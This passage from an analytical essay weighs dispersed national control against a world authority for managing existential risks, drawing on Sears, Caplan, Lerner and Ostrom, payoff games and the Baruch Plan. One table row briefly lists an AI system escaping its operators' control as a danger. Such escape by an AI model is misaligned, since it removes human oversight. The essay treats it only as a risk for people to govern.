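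In the example of ten states, where a state that contributes gives up 2 units and brings every state 1, three states can gain by cooperating even if the other seven contribute nothing. Suppose the three agree that each will contribute only as long as the other two do. Each then receives 3 units and gives up 2, for a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the agreement collapses and that state gains nothing, so all three have a reason to stay. Two states would not be enough, since each would receive 2 units and give up 2.

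The three payers and seven non-payers together gain 24 units, far fewer than the 80 they would gain if all ten paid. Each state would also rather be one of the non-payers, who gain 3 units each, so the talks may fail over who joins. The group would also be hard to enlarge. If a fourth state joined, each payer would gain 2 units, but any one of them could then gain 3 by leaving while the other three continued. A larger group would have to penalise states that left or agree that the whole arrangement would end if any did.

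Whether a few actors are enough also depends on the kind of good. For weakest-link goods such as laboratory safety, the list must include everyone with the capability, and it grows as a technology becomes cheaper. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, it would include almost everybody. The reply therefore works best for technologies that are still expensive.

It also gives up the idea that humanity is choosing, because the pivotal actors would pursue their own interests and billions of people would live with decisions they had no part in.

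### Who speaks for humanity

If humanity cannot choose, anyone who claims to act in its name is choosing for it, so the objection is also a warning about power. The debate over this objection began largely with political scientist Nathan Sears's attempt to make human survival an aim of security policy.

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that governments should treat man-made threats to civilisation or human survival as a matter of security, with the aim of protecting humankind. He thought the two existing frameworks were inadequate. "National security" protects states and could even make matters worse, for instance if each state sought safety by acquiring more of a dangerous technology. "Human security", which focuses on the safety of individuals, also has serious limitations when the threat is to humankind as a whole.

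Sears drew on securitization theory, developed by the Copenhagen School of international relations. It holds that leaders who persuade people that something threatens the survival of what they value can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. On the scale of all humanity, this process is called macrosecuritization. Sears went on to study whether great powers had accepted such claims in the past.

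In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit him with making explicit what other writers on existential risk had left vague. But they fear that his framework could serve a "global security elite" that presents its own interests as those of humanity. Colonial powers excluded many people from their idea of humanity, and governments have used violence in the name of civilisation. Treating humanity as one population also hides that some groups produce far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

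Hobson and Corry add that a threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be distant and uncertain. If governments may take emergency measures against risks, the emergency could last indefinitely. They also doubt that ideas developed for sovereign states can be applied to the planet without tacitly assuming a world state. Their argument is mainly conceptual and historical. They explain how the framework could go wrong, but they don't estimate how likely that is or compare it with the danger of leaving security to rival states.

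The best answer on Sears's behalf is to distinguish the people a policy protects from the people who decide on it. Smallpox eradication benefited all of humanity, but identifiable governments and WHO officials ran it, and others could criticise them by name. A policy that aims at human survival can still be required to state who may act, with what powers, for how long and subject to whose review. Hobson and Corry could fairly reply that emergencies are exactly when governments ignore such limits. That is a strong reason to define the powers narrowly in advance, but it doesn't make national security a safer framework, because governments also misuse emergency powers in its name.

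### The call to democratise judgments about risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp extend the criticism from policy to research. They quote Ord's remark that if we steer humanity to safety "we will have time to think", and ask who "we" is. They argue that the most influential work on existential risk rests on an unusual combination of beliefs: that technologically enhanced beings could live much better lives than present humans, that a future with more happy lives is better, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now.

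These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, as Cremer and Kemp read it, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. They think few people would agree, though they acknowledge that there is little research on the wider public's views. Ord's definition refers more neutrally to humanity's potential, but Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers then have to decide what that potential is before they can say what threatens it, a decision Ord would leave to the long reflection.

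Cremer and Kemp also worry about a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to emergencies by tightening their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths under governments with more emergency powers, after controlling for severity and size. The study is suggestive, but countries with such powers may differ in other ways that increase deaths, and natural disasters are a poor model for engineered pandemics.

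Their remedy is to include people with more varied values in the research and to submit policy proposals to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens. They give three reasons. First, the future of the species concerns everybody. Second, diverse groups tend to judge better, a claim they base partly on the Hong and Page simulations that Day also cites. Third, voters can restrain extreme measures because they would bear the consequences. They support the third reason by pointing out that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures.

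Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would probably agree that extinction is worth avoiding, and a defender of the existing research could start there. Researchers can estimate the chance that a pathogen would kill everyone without settling what an ideal future looks like, and Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend keeping these two inquiries separate. Their criticism is therefore strongest where a policy requires trade-offs, for example between privacy and a lower risk of attack, because it is hard to see why a small group of researchers should decide those.

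The harder question for their proposal is who would convene the assembly and who would obey it. Voters restrain their own government through elections, but they cannot dismiss a foreign government whose laboratory endangers them. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include roughly 180 from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. After hearing experts and one another, its members might notice a contradiction like that of the three blocs and revise their views, which a simple referendum would not let them do. Governments would learn from their recommendation what an informed cross-section of humanity thought about a particular risk. But unless the assembly had some power over the states and companies concerned, each government would decide for itself whether to follow the recommendation.

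## The case for keeping power dispersed

Defenders of dispersed control think each government's freedom to refuse outside direction protects against bad orders, though advocates of a world authority consider it a weakness because governments can also ignore good advice. Without an authority above all governments, nobody can impose their mistakes or their rule on everyone else.

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) defends dispersed power against the idea that threats to all humanity call for global governance. In the biblical story, people who remember the Flood start building a tower to reach heaven, and God stops them by dividing their language. Lerner takes the story to suggest that division is good for humanity. He thinks the usual argument for global governance rests on little more than repeating the word "global", since countries' interests differ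 with each threat. Germany covers only 0.07% of the Earth's surface, so an asteroid is very unlikely to land there, while countries with crowded coasts have more to fear from an impact at sea. Moderate warming might increase harvests in Russia and Canada. Lerner expects a global sovereign with modern technology and a "crusading faith to save Mankind" to threaten liberty more than nation-states do. He warns against exaggerating this danger, but would count it as a possible global catastrophe.

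Lerner and the economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, all in this camp, have taught at George Mason University in Virginia, and writers in the camp often cite one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently. But they describe several different ways a world authority could go wrong, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

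### No refuge and no rival

"The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains how a world tyranny could last. In his account, the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were extremely stable as long as their leaders believed in them. They softened when a less committed leader took over, as Khrushchev did after Stalin and Deng after Mao. Senior officials lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

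A totalitarian regime that closed its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, couldn't borrow ideas, and in the long run it would fall so far behind that other countries could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

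North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. Its government has survived since 1948 next to South Korea, now a rich democracy, and its nuclear weapons make removing it very risky. A free neighbour can still help by taking in people who escape. The first objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

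Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, and they don't fit well with his statement that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the chance of a single country were 50%, that case alone would contribute 12.5 percentage points, more than his 5% total. The figures are consistent only if the chance of a single country is 20% or less, or if he expects a world government under which separate countries survive. Unification may also not explain the whole gap between 0.1% and 25%, since a tyrant could be the one who unifies the world. Caplan, however, expects any world government to begin democratically and fears what it might become.

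### Capture by one faction

A world authority could do great harm even without a totalitarian ideology if a group with narrow interests took control of it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2022) accuses Bostrom of confusing a government's ability to reduce risk with its willingness to do so. National governments already have the power to correct many harms within their borders, yet few have a national carbon tax and most subsidise cars and fossil fuels, because organised groups gain from these policies and everybody else bears the costs. A world authority could spread such costs over billions more people. It would also attract every ambitious religious, ethnic or business group, whether or not it cared about existential risk.

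Voters might restrain such groups, but the Cato Institute expects them to know even less about a world government's policies than about their own government's. Lerner adds that people must settle who may vote and how to count the votes before they can hold officials to account by voting. He complains that the phrase "democratic governance" leaves both questions open, so officials can claim a majority's support without having to win an election.

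Lerner's own example of accountability is weaker. He credits the speed of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to American scientists working under politically accountable supervision. But the project was secret, so voters did not know about it and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. It may show that one government can act faster than many, but it is poor evidence that voters had control.

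Tabarrok argues against a state with universal surveillance and armed police. One commenter on the essay objected that he exaggerates what Bostrom recommends. A body that could only count warheads or inspect laboratories would be at less risk of capture. Tabarrok thinks that agreements and monitoring have helped restrain nuclear weapons, and he accepts that more policing of the most dangerous technologies could bring some easy gains.

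### One mistake applied everywhere

Even honest, well-meaning officials would make mistakes. When countries follow different rules, a bad rule does limited damage, and other countries can see that it is bad. A world authority's mistake would apply to everyone, and there would be no other system to compare it with.

Lerner thinks large institutions are especially prone to such errors, because analysts advance by telling their superiors what they want to hear. His examples include Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 attack and most American analysts' failure to foresee the Soviet Union's collapse. These are failures of national agencies, so they show that experts can be wrong together, but not that a world body would do worse.

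Lerner also argues for redundancy. Suppose ten teams of five people look for the solution to a problem, and each team has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which Lerner believes is considerably higher than the chance for all fifty people working as one team. This calculation only holds if the teams are independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had more than one seal in each joint of its rocket boosters, but cold weather affected all of them in the same way. Countries that train their scientists at the same universities and copy each other's rules may also share a blind spot.

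In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson objects that a world government could decay as it ages. He points out that large software systems become so entangled that programmers eventually replace them, legal codes grow more complex, and older firms grow more slowly. Competition lets new systems replace old ones, but a world government would have no competitor. Hanson already sees the beginnings of this, because the experts who advise governments on pandemics, medicine or nuclear power belong to an international community whose consensus few countries dare to defy.

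The post also lists advantages of global governance, including more trade and fewer wars, and presents the decay of a world government as a possibility to investigate. The comparison with firms and software can't establish how a world government would age. Decay would also make a tyranny less likely to last. If a world government grew rigid and then collapsed, as empires have done, people might lose a great deal but could start again. Caplan, however, thinks stagnation would help a world tyranny survive, since nobody outside could exploit that stagnation. Hanson and Caplan could both be right about the damage, but they disagree about how long it would last.

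Hanson also worries about a world government that succeeds. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers one that has written down widely shared "sacred goals" as measurable outcomes and pursues them. If the goals were slightly wrong, a more competent government would do more harm.

### Surveillance that protects the rulers

Universal monitoring would help rulers find their opponents. Tabarrok expects a world surveillance state to treat staying in power as part of its mission, because it could not prevent catastrophes after losing power. It would then have reasons to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that might enrich a rival group. It would also have reasons to develop the most dangerous technologies, since it would need advanced AI to watch everybody and perhaps nuclear weapons to defeat a rebellion.

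Caplan argues that the main threat to a totalitarian regime comes from secret sceptics who rise within the ruling party, and that ordinary surveillance, such as cameras, does little to expose them. He worries more about brain scans that detect disloyalty, genetic screening for obedience and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. But software that analysed every official's private conversations might detect some of the disloyalty that he expected brain scans to reveal, and Bostrom's "freedom tags" would record those conversations. Exempting officials from the tags would protect sceptics in the government, but would also leave officials free to plot.

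Monitoring could also make defences worse. Adam Thierer's 2023 study for the American think tank R Street Institute, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, points out that good and bad uses of robotics rely on much the same science. Inspectors would therefore have to watch researchers working on beneficial projects too. Some of them might give up for fear of losing trade secrets or attracting an official's suspicion.

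### What would replace a central authority

Lerner would leave responsibility with national governments, which have budgets, laws and voters. His best example is the search for dangerous asteroids, done largely by NASA, which the US Congress funds and supervises. He also wants to use national pride. President Kennedy told Americans in his 1962 speech on going to the Moon that they had to be first, and the rivalry with the Soviet Union helped get them there.

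When countries set different rules, they can compare the results. If one country licenses gene-editing laboratories and another relies on insurance and lawsuits, both can learn which method prevents more accidents. This works for accidents that stay local, but nobody could learn much from a rule whose first failure killed most of humanity. Companies may also choose the country with the weakest rules over the one with the best.

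Where governments do need to coordinate, Thierer prefers soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements. He recommends constant communication between countries, agreements among small groups of governments, and ethical standards from professional bodies and AI developers. He considers a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work, partly because treaties have failed to bind the states that matter most. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale afterwards. Thierer does accept that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary rules. His study covers only AI and robotics, and soft law may be less suitable for a virus that one careless laboratory could release.

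Lerner doubts that soft law could restrain scientists when money and fame reward a dangerous experiment and no government forbids it. Yet he also suggests that AI researchers try to avoid harsher regulation by adopting voluntary guidelines like those biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The two statements are compatible if soft law works mainly when a government is ready to impose hard law. In that case, soft law would be least reliable in countries whose governments want the experiment to go ahead.

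The best evidence that people can cooperate without a central ruler comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village commons and Spanish irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for centuries. The users decided who had access, chose or supervised the monitors, and punished first offences lightly and repeat offences more severely. In later work on climate change, she used the idea of polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-makers each make some of the rules. She argued that cities, regions and states could start cutting emissions before a world treaty existed and learn from one another. She acknowledged that some would leave the effort to others and that polluting activities could move elsewhere.

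Swiss farmers could see when a neighbour grazed too many cows and fine him before the pasture was ruined. A secret laboratory is harder to detect, and its first violation could be catastrophic. Ostrom also expected that managing large systems successfully would require several levels of organisation, with larger bodies handling what smaller ones could not. Polycentric governance therefore leaves room for global bodies, provided they don't take over all the work of the smaller ones.

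### Protective technology before dangerous technology

Dispersed control would be safer if defences were good enough to make perfect restraint unnecessary. Several writers start from Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which he saw as useful but insufficient, and put more faith in it than he did.

*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to do harm, defensive technologies limit the harm it does, and substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide similar benefits with less danger. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the idea a political purpose in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants developers to favour technologies, such as better air filtration, vaccines and secure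 software, that help people defend themselves without relying on a central power.

Preventive policing has to stop almost every attacker, but defences against disease can work even if they let some infections through. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak shrinks once protective measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Suppose cleaner air prevents half of them and a vaccine prevents half of the rest. Each case then leads to 0.75 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. Against a virus that spread from each person to ten others, the measures would have to prevent more than 90% of infections, and somebody would have to put them in place before people became ill.

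Tabarrok goes further and argues that faster progress in general may reduce risk. He assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote among the inventions still to come. Suppose ten inventions include one dangerous one and its antidote. If they arrive one at a time in random order, the dangerous one comes before its antidote half the time. If they arrive in two random batches of five, the two have a 4/9 chance of arriving together, so the dangerous one comes first only about 28% of the time. Faster progress would also shorten the wait for the antidote when the dangerous invention does come first. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses that invention, cutting the wait from twenty years to ten lowers the risk of disaster from about 18% to about 10%.

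The argument depends heavily on the assumption that an antidote becomes useful as soon as somebody invents it. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and accepted by the public, and these steps may not speed up when research does. Some weapons may have no adequate antidote, and a defence that only one side has can be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty, partly because a country that could stop a retaliation already weakened by its own attack would have more reason to strike first.

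In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), Hanson questions whether the danger from small groups is growing, writing that he has yet to see a data series showing that individuals or small groups can do more damage than before. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, since other extreme cases point towards less government. The absence of a trend is a good reason not to build a surveillance state now, but it is weak evidence about the danger from inventions that don't exist yet, as is the rarity of catastrophic attacks so far.

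### Which dangers dispersed control can handle

The arithmetic in Lerner's example of ten teams also counts against his argument. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous virus, the chance that at least one does is again 65%. Barrett's classification implies that independent efforts help when only one has to succeed to save everybody, but add to the risk when any single failure could endanger everybody.

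| Danger | What dispersed control offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid, or a new disease that needs a vaccine | Several independent attempts to find a solution | A guarantee that the successful country will share it |
| A virus that could escape from any laboratory | Local safety rules, detection, vaccines and clean air | A way to make the most careless country improve |
| Greenhouse gases | Experiments with taxes and cheaper clean energy | A way to make countries share the cost |
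| Rival states with a reason to strike first | Deterrence and voluntary arms control | Anyone who can make all sides disarm |
| An AI system that escapes its operators' control | Different safety methods to compare | A way to stop the least careful developer |
| World tyranny | Refuges and rival states | A guarantee that one state won't conquer the others |

Lerner concedes that in an apocalyptic health crisis, a decisive cure would most likely come from central government planning. This goes against the view that smaller and more numerous units are always better, but it does not commit him to a world authority, because one national government could do the planning.

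The case for dispersed control of AI depends heavily on what a dangerous system requires. Thierer argues that computing power and data are much easier to obtain than uranium and have countless innocent uses. If a home computer were enough to build a catastrophic system, a world authority would struggle to prevent it, but so would every national government. If the system needed a very large data centre, inspectors could find it, and leaving each country to make its own rules would be harder to defend.

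### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

A simple calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a global catastrophe over some long period is 20% under dispersed control. Suppose also that a world authority would reduce it to 5% but add a chance *t* of permanent tyranny, which would be *v* times as bad as the catastrophe. If one catastrophe counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.20 without the authority and 0.05 + *vt* with it. The authority therefore reduces expected harm only if *vt* is less than 0.15. This ignores any overlap between the outcomes, such as a tyranny that also suffers a catastrophe.

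| How bad tyranny is (*v*) | Highest acceptable *t* | If *t* is 1% | If *t* is 5% | If *t* is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as the catastrophe | 30% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Equally bad | 15% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Twice as bad | 7.5% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Ten times as bad | 1.5% | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The value of *v* depends on the catastrophe. If it kills 15% of humanity and the survivors rebuild, a permanent tyranny could easily be ten times as bad. If it kills everyone, people may disagree about whether *v* is above 1. Caplan suggests that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but someone who expects most people under a dictatorship to have lives worth living would put *v* below 1. The case for a world authority is therefore stronger when the danger is extinction than when it is a disaster people could recover from.

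With Caplan's figure of 25%, the authority would be acceptable only if tyranny were less than 0.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. But that figure is for a world with one country left, and a treaty body with inspectors would leave the countries in place. Also, *t* should measure only the increase in the chance of tyranny, since rival states can produce a world tyranny too. If the chance were 3% under dispersed control and 5% under a world authority, *t* would be 2%. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. He has also suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan doubts that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough.

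The 15-point reduction in catastrophe risk is no better established than *t*. If the authority reduced the risk only from 20% to 15%, perhaps because it developed dangerous weapons of its own, each acceptable value of *t* would fall to a third of its value in the table. Conversely, if a world tyranny would probably decay within a century, *v* would be lower and the acceptable *t* higher. The calculation doesn't settle which system to choose, but it shows which estimates people would have to change to change their minds. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he mainly disputes that humanity's situation is so desperate.

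### Whether limits on a stronger institution could hold

People who want stronger institutions reply that the present system is dangerous too. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained of a "strong libertarian bias" among people who study catastrophic risks, and pointed out that anarchy, like government, has risks. *Are competing nation states already in lock in*, a question on an online forum, presents a related argument without necessarily endorsing it. Countries that stop competing for power lose to those that continue, so the world may already be stuck in a harmful arrangement that nobody can leave. Dispersed control also leaves some power highly concentrated, since the leaders of a few nuclear states could each kill a large part of humanity.

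They also reply that few people want an all-powerful world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that some scholars envision a formal world state and others a much looser system. A reader commenting on *Will World Government Rot?* suggested a central body that would deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to others.

Suppose that such a narrow body reduced the catastrophe risk from 20% to 10% and added a 1% chance of tyranny, while a full authority reduced it to 5% and added a 5% chance. The net benefit would be 0.10 − 0.01*v* for the narrow body and 0.15 − 0.05*v* for the full one. The narrow body would be better if tyranny was more than 1.25 times as bad as the catastrophe, and it would be worth having as long as *v* was below 10. Much of the disagreement between the camps would disappear if an institution with figures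 like these could be built.

A narrow mandate can grow, however. Caplan warns that a world environmental agency powerful enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' economic policy. A mandate to prevent catastrophic uses of AI could similarly lead officials into schools, hospitals and private communications, because AI is used in all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 without becoming a world government, but it has no army and relies on states to punish violations. Its record is therefore reassuring only about agencies too weak to coerce a great power.

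Expiry dates have a mixed record. The German Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. A parliament that his party controlled renewed it twice, and Hitler then extended it himself. The US Congress attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and renewed them repeatedly, but three lapsed in 2020 when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a renewal. An expiry date is therefore more useful if several independent bodies must agree to any extension. Even then, the cameras and databases would remain after the legal power to use them lapsed.

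In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin suggested an emergency measure that combines several of these limits. Large-scale AI hardware would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. By withholding approval, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The approvals would apply to all the machines or none, so nobody could use them to shut down a rival while running their own machines. This makes the power much harder to abuse for ordinary political purposes. The three bodies could still threaten a worldwide shutdown to obtain something else, and a state that made its own chips could design them to run without approval.

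Divided powers last only if somebody can enforce the division. A court can order a world authority to stop spying on its critics, but the order will have little effect if the authority commands the only effective force. One answer is to make the authority stronger than any one state but weaker than a large coalition. If ten states each had one unit of military strength and the authority had three, it could defeat one or two law-breaking states but not four that united against its abuses. The same four could also unite to protect an illegal weapons programme. Actual states are also very unequal. Most coalitions could do little to restrain a force strong enough to disarm the United States, Russia or China against its will, and an attempt to use that force could start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent.

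## Whether rival great powers accept common control

Controlling the most expensive technologies would need the consent of only a few governments, but these governments fear one another. Each has to decide whether to limit itself without knowing what its rivals will do.

### A game between two rivals

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race to develop a dangerous weapon or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

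| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. If a state expects its rival to hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A state that puts the probability at 60% will race, because racing is then worth 2.6 and holding back only 2.4. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing and get 2 units each instead of 4.

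If the weapon would let a state that races alone dominate its rival, the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however likely the rival is to show restraint. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so reassurance alone can't help.

Penalties can make restraint the better choice again. If inspectors catch half of all violations and sanctions take 4 units from the lone racer for each violation caught, the expected penalty is 2 units. This lowers the lone racer's payoff from 5 back to 3, so a state does better by holding back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the sanctions would have to be 20 units to have the same effect.

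Inspection also protects the state that holds back. Suppose it gives that state enough warning to start catching up, raising its worst outcome from 0 to 1.5. In the first version of the game, restraint is then worth 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and it beats racing once *p* is above 1/3, so the two states need half as much trust as they would without the warning.

Rivals that face each other for many years can also penalise cheating by holding back only as long as the other side does. In the second version, a state that breaks this mutual restraint gains 1 unit in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. This deters cheating only if the rival can respond later. If a government believes that a short lead in some technology would settle the contest for good, it has little reason to worry about retaliation.

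### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears wanted governments to treat human survival as an aim of security policy, and his doctoral dissertation, finished shortly before his death in 2023, examined why they seldom do. He argued that because no world body can speak or act for humanity, the great powers together decide whether a threat to everyone gets an extraordinary response. He called their usual inaction "macrosecuritization failure".

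Two ways of describing a danger compete for leaders' attention. In one, the technology threatens humanity and the great powers have to control it together. In the other, a rival threatens the nation and the technology is a means of defence. Sears argued that common control fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology. He used three variables to explain which fear wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
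- the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade a state of a threat;
- what political leaders themselves believe about threats.

He examined three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI from 2014 onwards.

The payoffs in the two-state game are assumed, and Sears proposed a theory to explain where they come from. A lone lead may be worth 3 to a leader who mainly fears the technology and 5 to one who mainly fears the rival.

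Three cases can illustrate such a theory but can hardly test it. If each of the three variables is either favourable or unfavourable, the cases cover at most three of the eight possible combinations. The AI case was also unfinished when Sears wrote. Testing the theory would also require evidence of what leaders feared that is independent of what they eventually did, because otherwise any failure could count as proof that they feared their rivals more.

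Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, questioned how Sears had classified some of the record. His tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023), asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. He also suggested that the control of anti-ballistic missiles, under a treaty from the same year, was an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

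### How many states must agree

In a separate paper, Sears asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He assessed China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified, and he proposed that only these three should count as great powers.

A negotiation among three governments is much easier to imagine than one among nearly two hundred, but it still requires more trust than one between two. Suppose one racer is enough to ruin the agreement, and each state in the first version of the game must be two-thirds confident that both of its rivals will hold back. If it trusts them equally and treats their choices as independent, it must be about 82% confident in each, since 0.82 × 0.82 is roughly 0.67.

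The number of states that must agree also varies by technology. According to *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), the United States and Russia hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, so a large reduction could begin with those two. The essay also names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as the biggest developers of powerful AI models. Three are American and one is Chinese, so a first agreement on AI might not need Russia.

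Three states would be too few to control engineered pathogens, which Sears left out of this assessment, because a dangerous virus could escape from a laboratory in almost any country. His standard, the destruction of humanity, is also stricter than the usual definition of a global catastrophe. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might kill a large part of the world's population through famine, but that would not put either country on his list. Agreement among the three is therefore probably necessary to control the worst dangers, but not sufficient for all of them.

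### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at common control came closer to a world authority than anything great powers have seriously negotiated since. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before a race began. Two years later, a group working under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drew up a plan for the American government. The group thought inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear plants, because a state could turn a peaceful plant to military use. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility, leaving only safe activities to states.

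President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch said, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses the sentence as an epigraph. Baruch had added to the proposal swift punishment for violators and a rule that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the control system was working.

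Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss control. He also refused to give up the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

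Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would expose the other first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Accepting the other's plan therefore meant risking the worst payoff in the game, at least for a time, and neither side was close to two-thirds confident in the other.

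This fits Sears's theory well, as does the account in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the plan, blamed its loss of early support on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. For the same reason, they expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

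*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, places more weight on disagreement about the danger itself. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. Their doubts had some basis, since in mid-1946 the United States had around nine bombs, enough to destroy several cities but not humanity. By the time the danger was beyond dispute, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons, which made them hard to give up.

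The same article explains why leaders have kept the weapons since then. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, though a war that did happen would be far worse. In any one year, keeping the weapons may look worthwhile to the people alive at the time, who receive most of the benefit and pass much of the risk to later generations. Each generation faces the same temptation until the war comes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find something similar in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–92. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, that is, to treat them as a lasting condition.

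These explanations suggest different remedies. If fear of the rival was decisive, governments should try to improve relations before they attempt common control. If leaders doubted the danger, better evidence might have changed their minds, and it is best presented before the technology becomes part of national defence. The history of the Baruch Plan doesn't show which explanation is right, because distrust and doubt were both present.

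An extreme proposal can become respectable for a while. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously discussed giving up the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, largely because the bomb had been so shocking. A later shock could make governments similarly open to new ideas, though in the 1940s this was not enough to bring about common control.

### Two treaties of 1972

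The Biological Weapons Convention seems at first to have succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined ban in 1971, and the two superpowers and many other states signed the convention in April 1972. It prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons.

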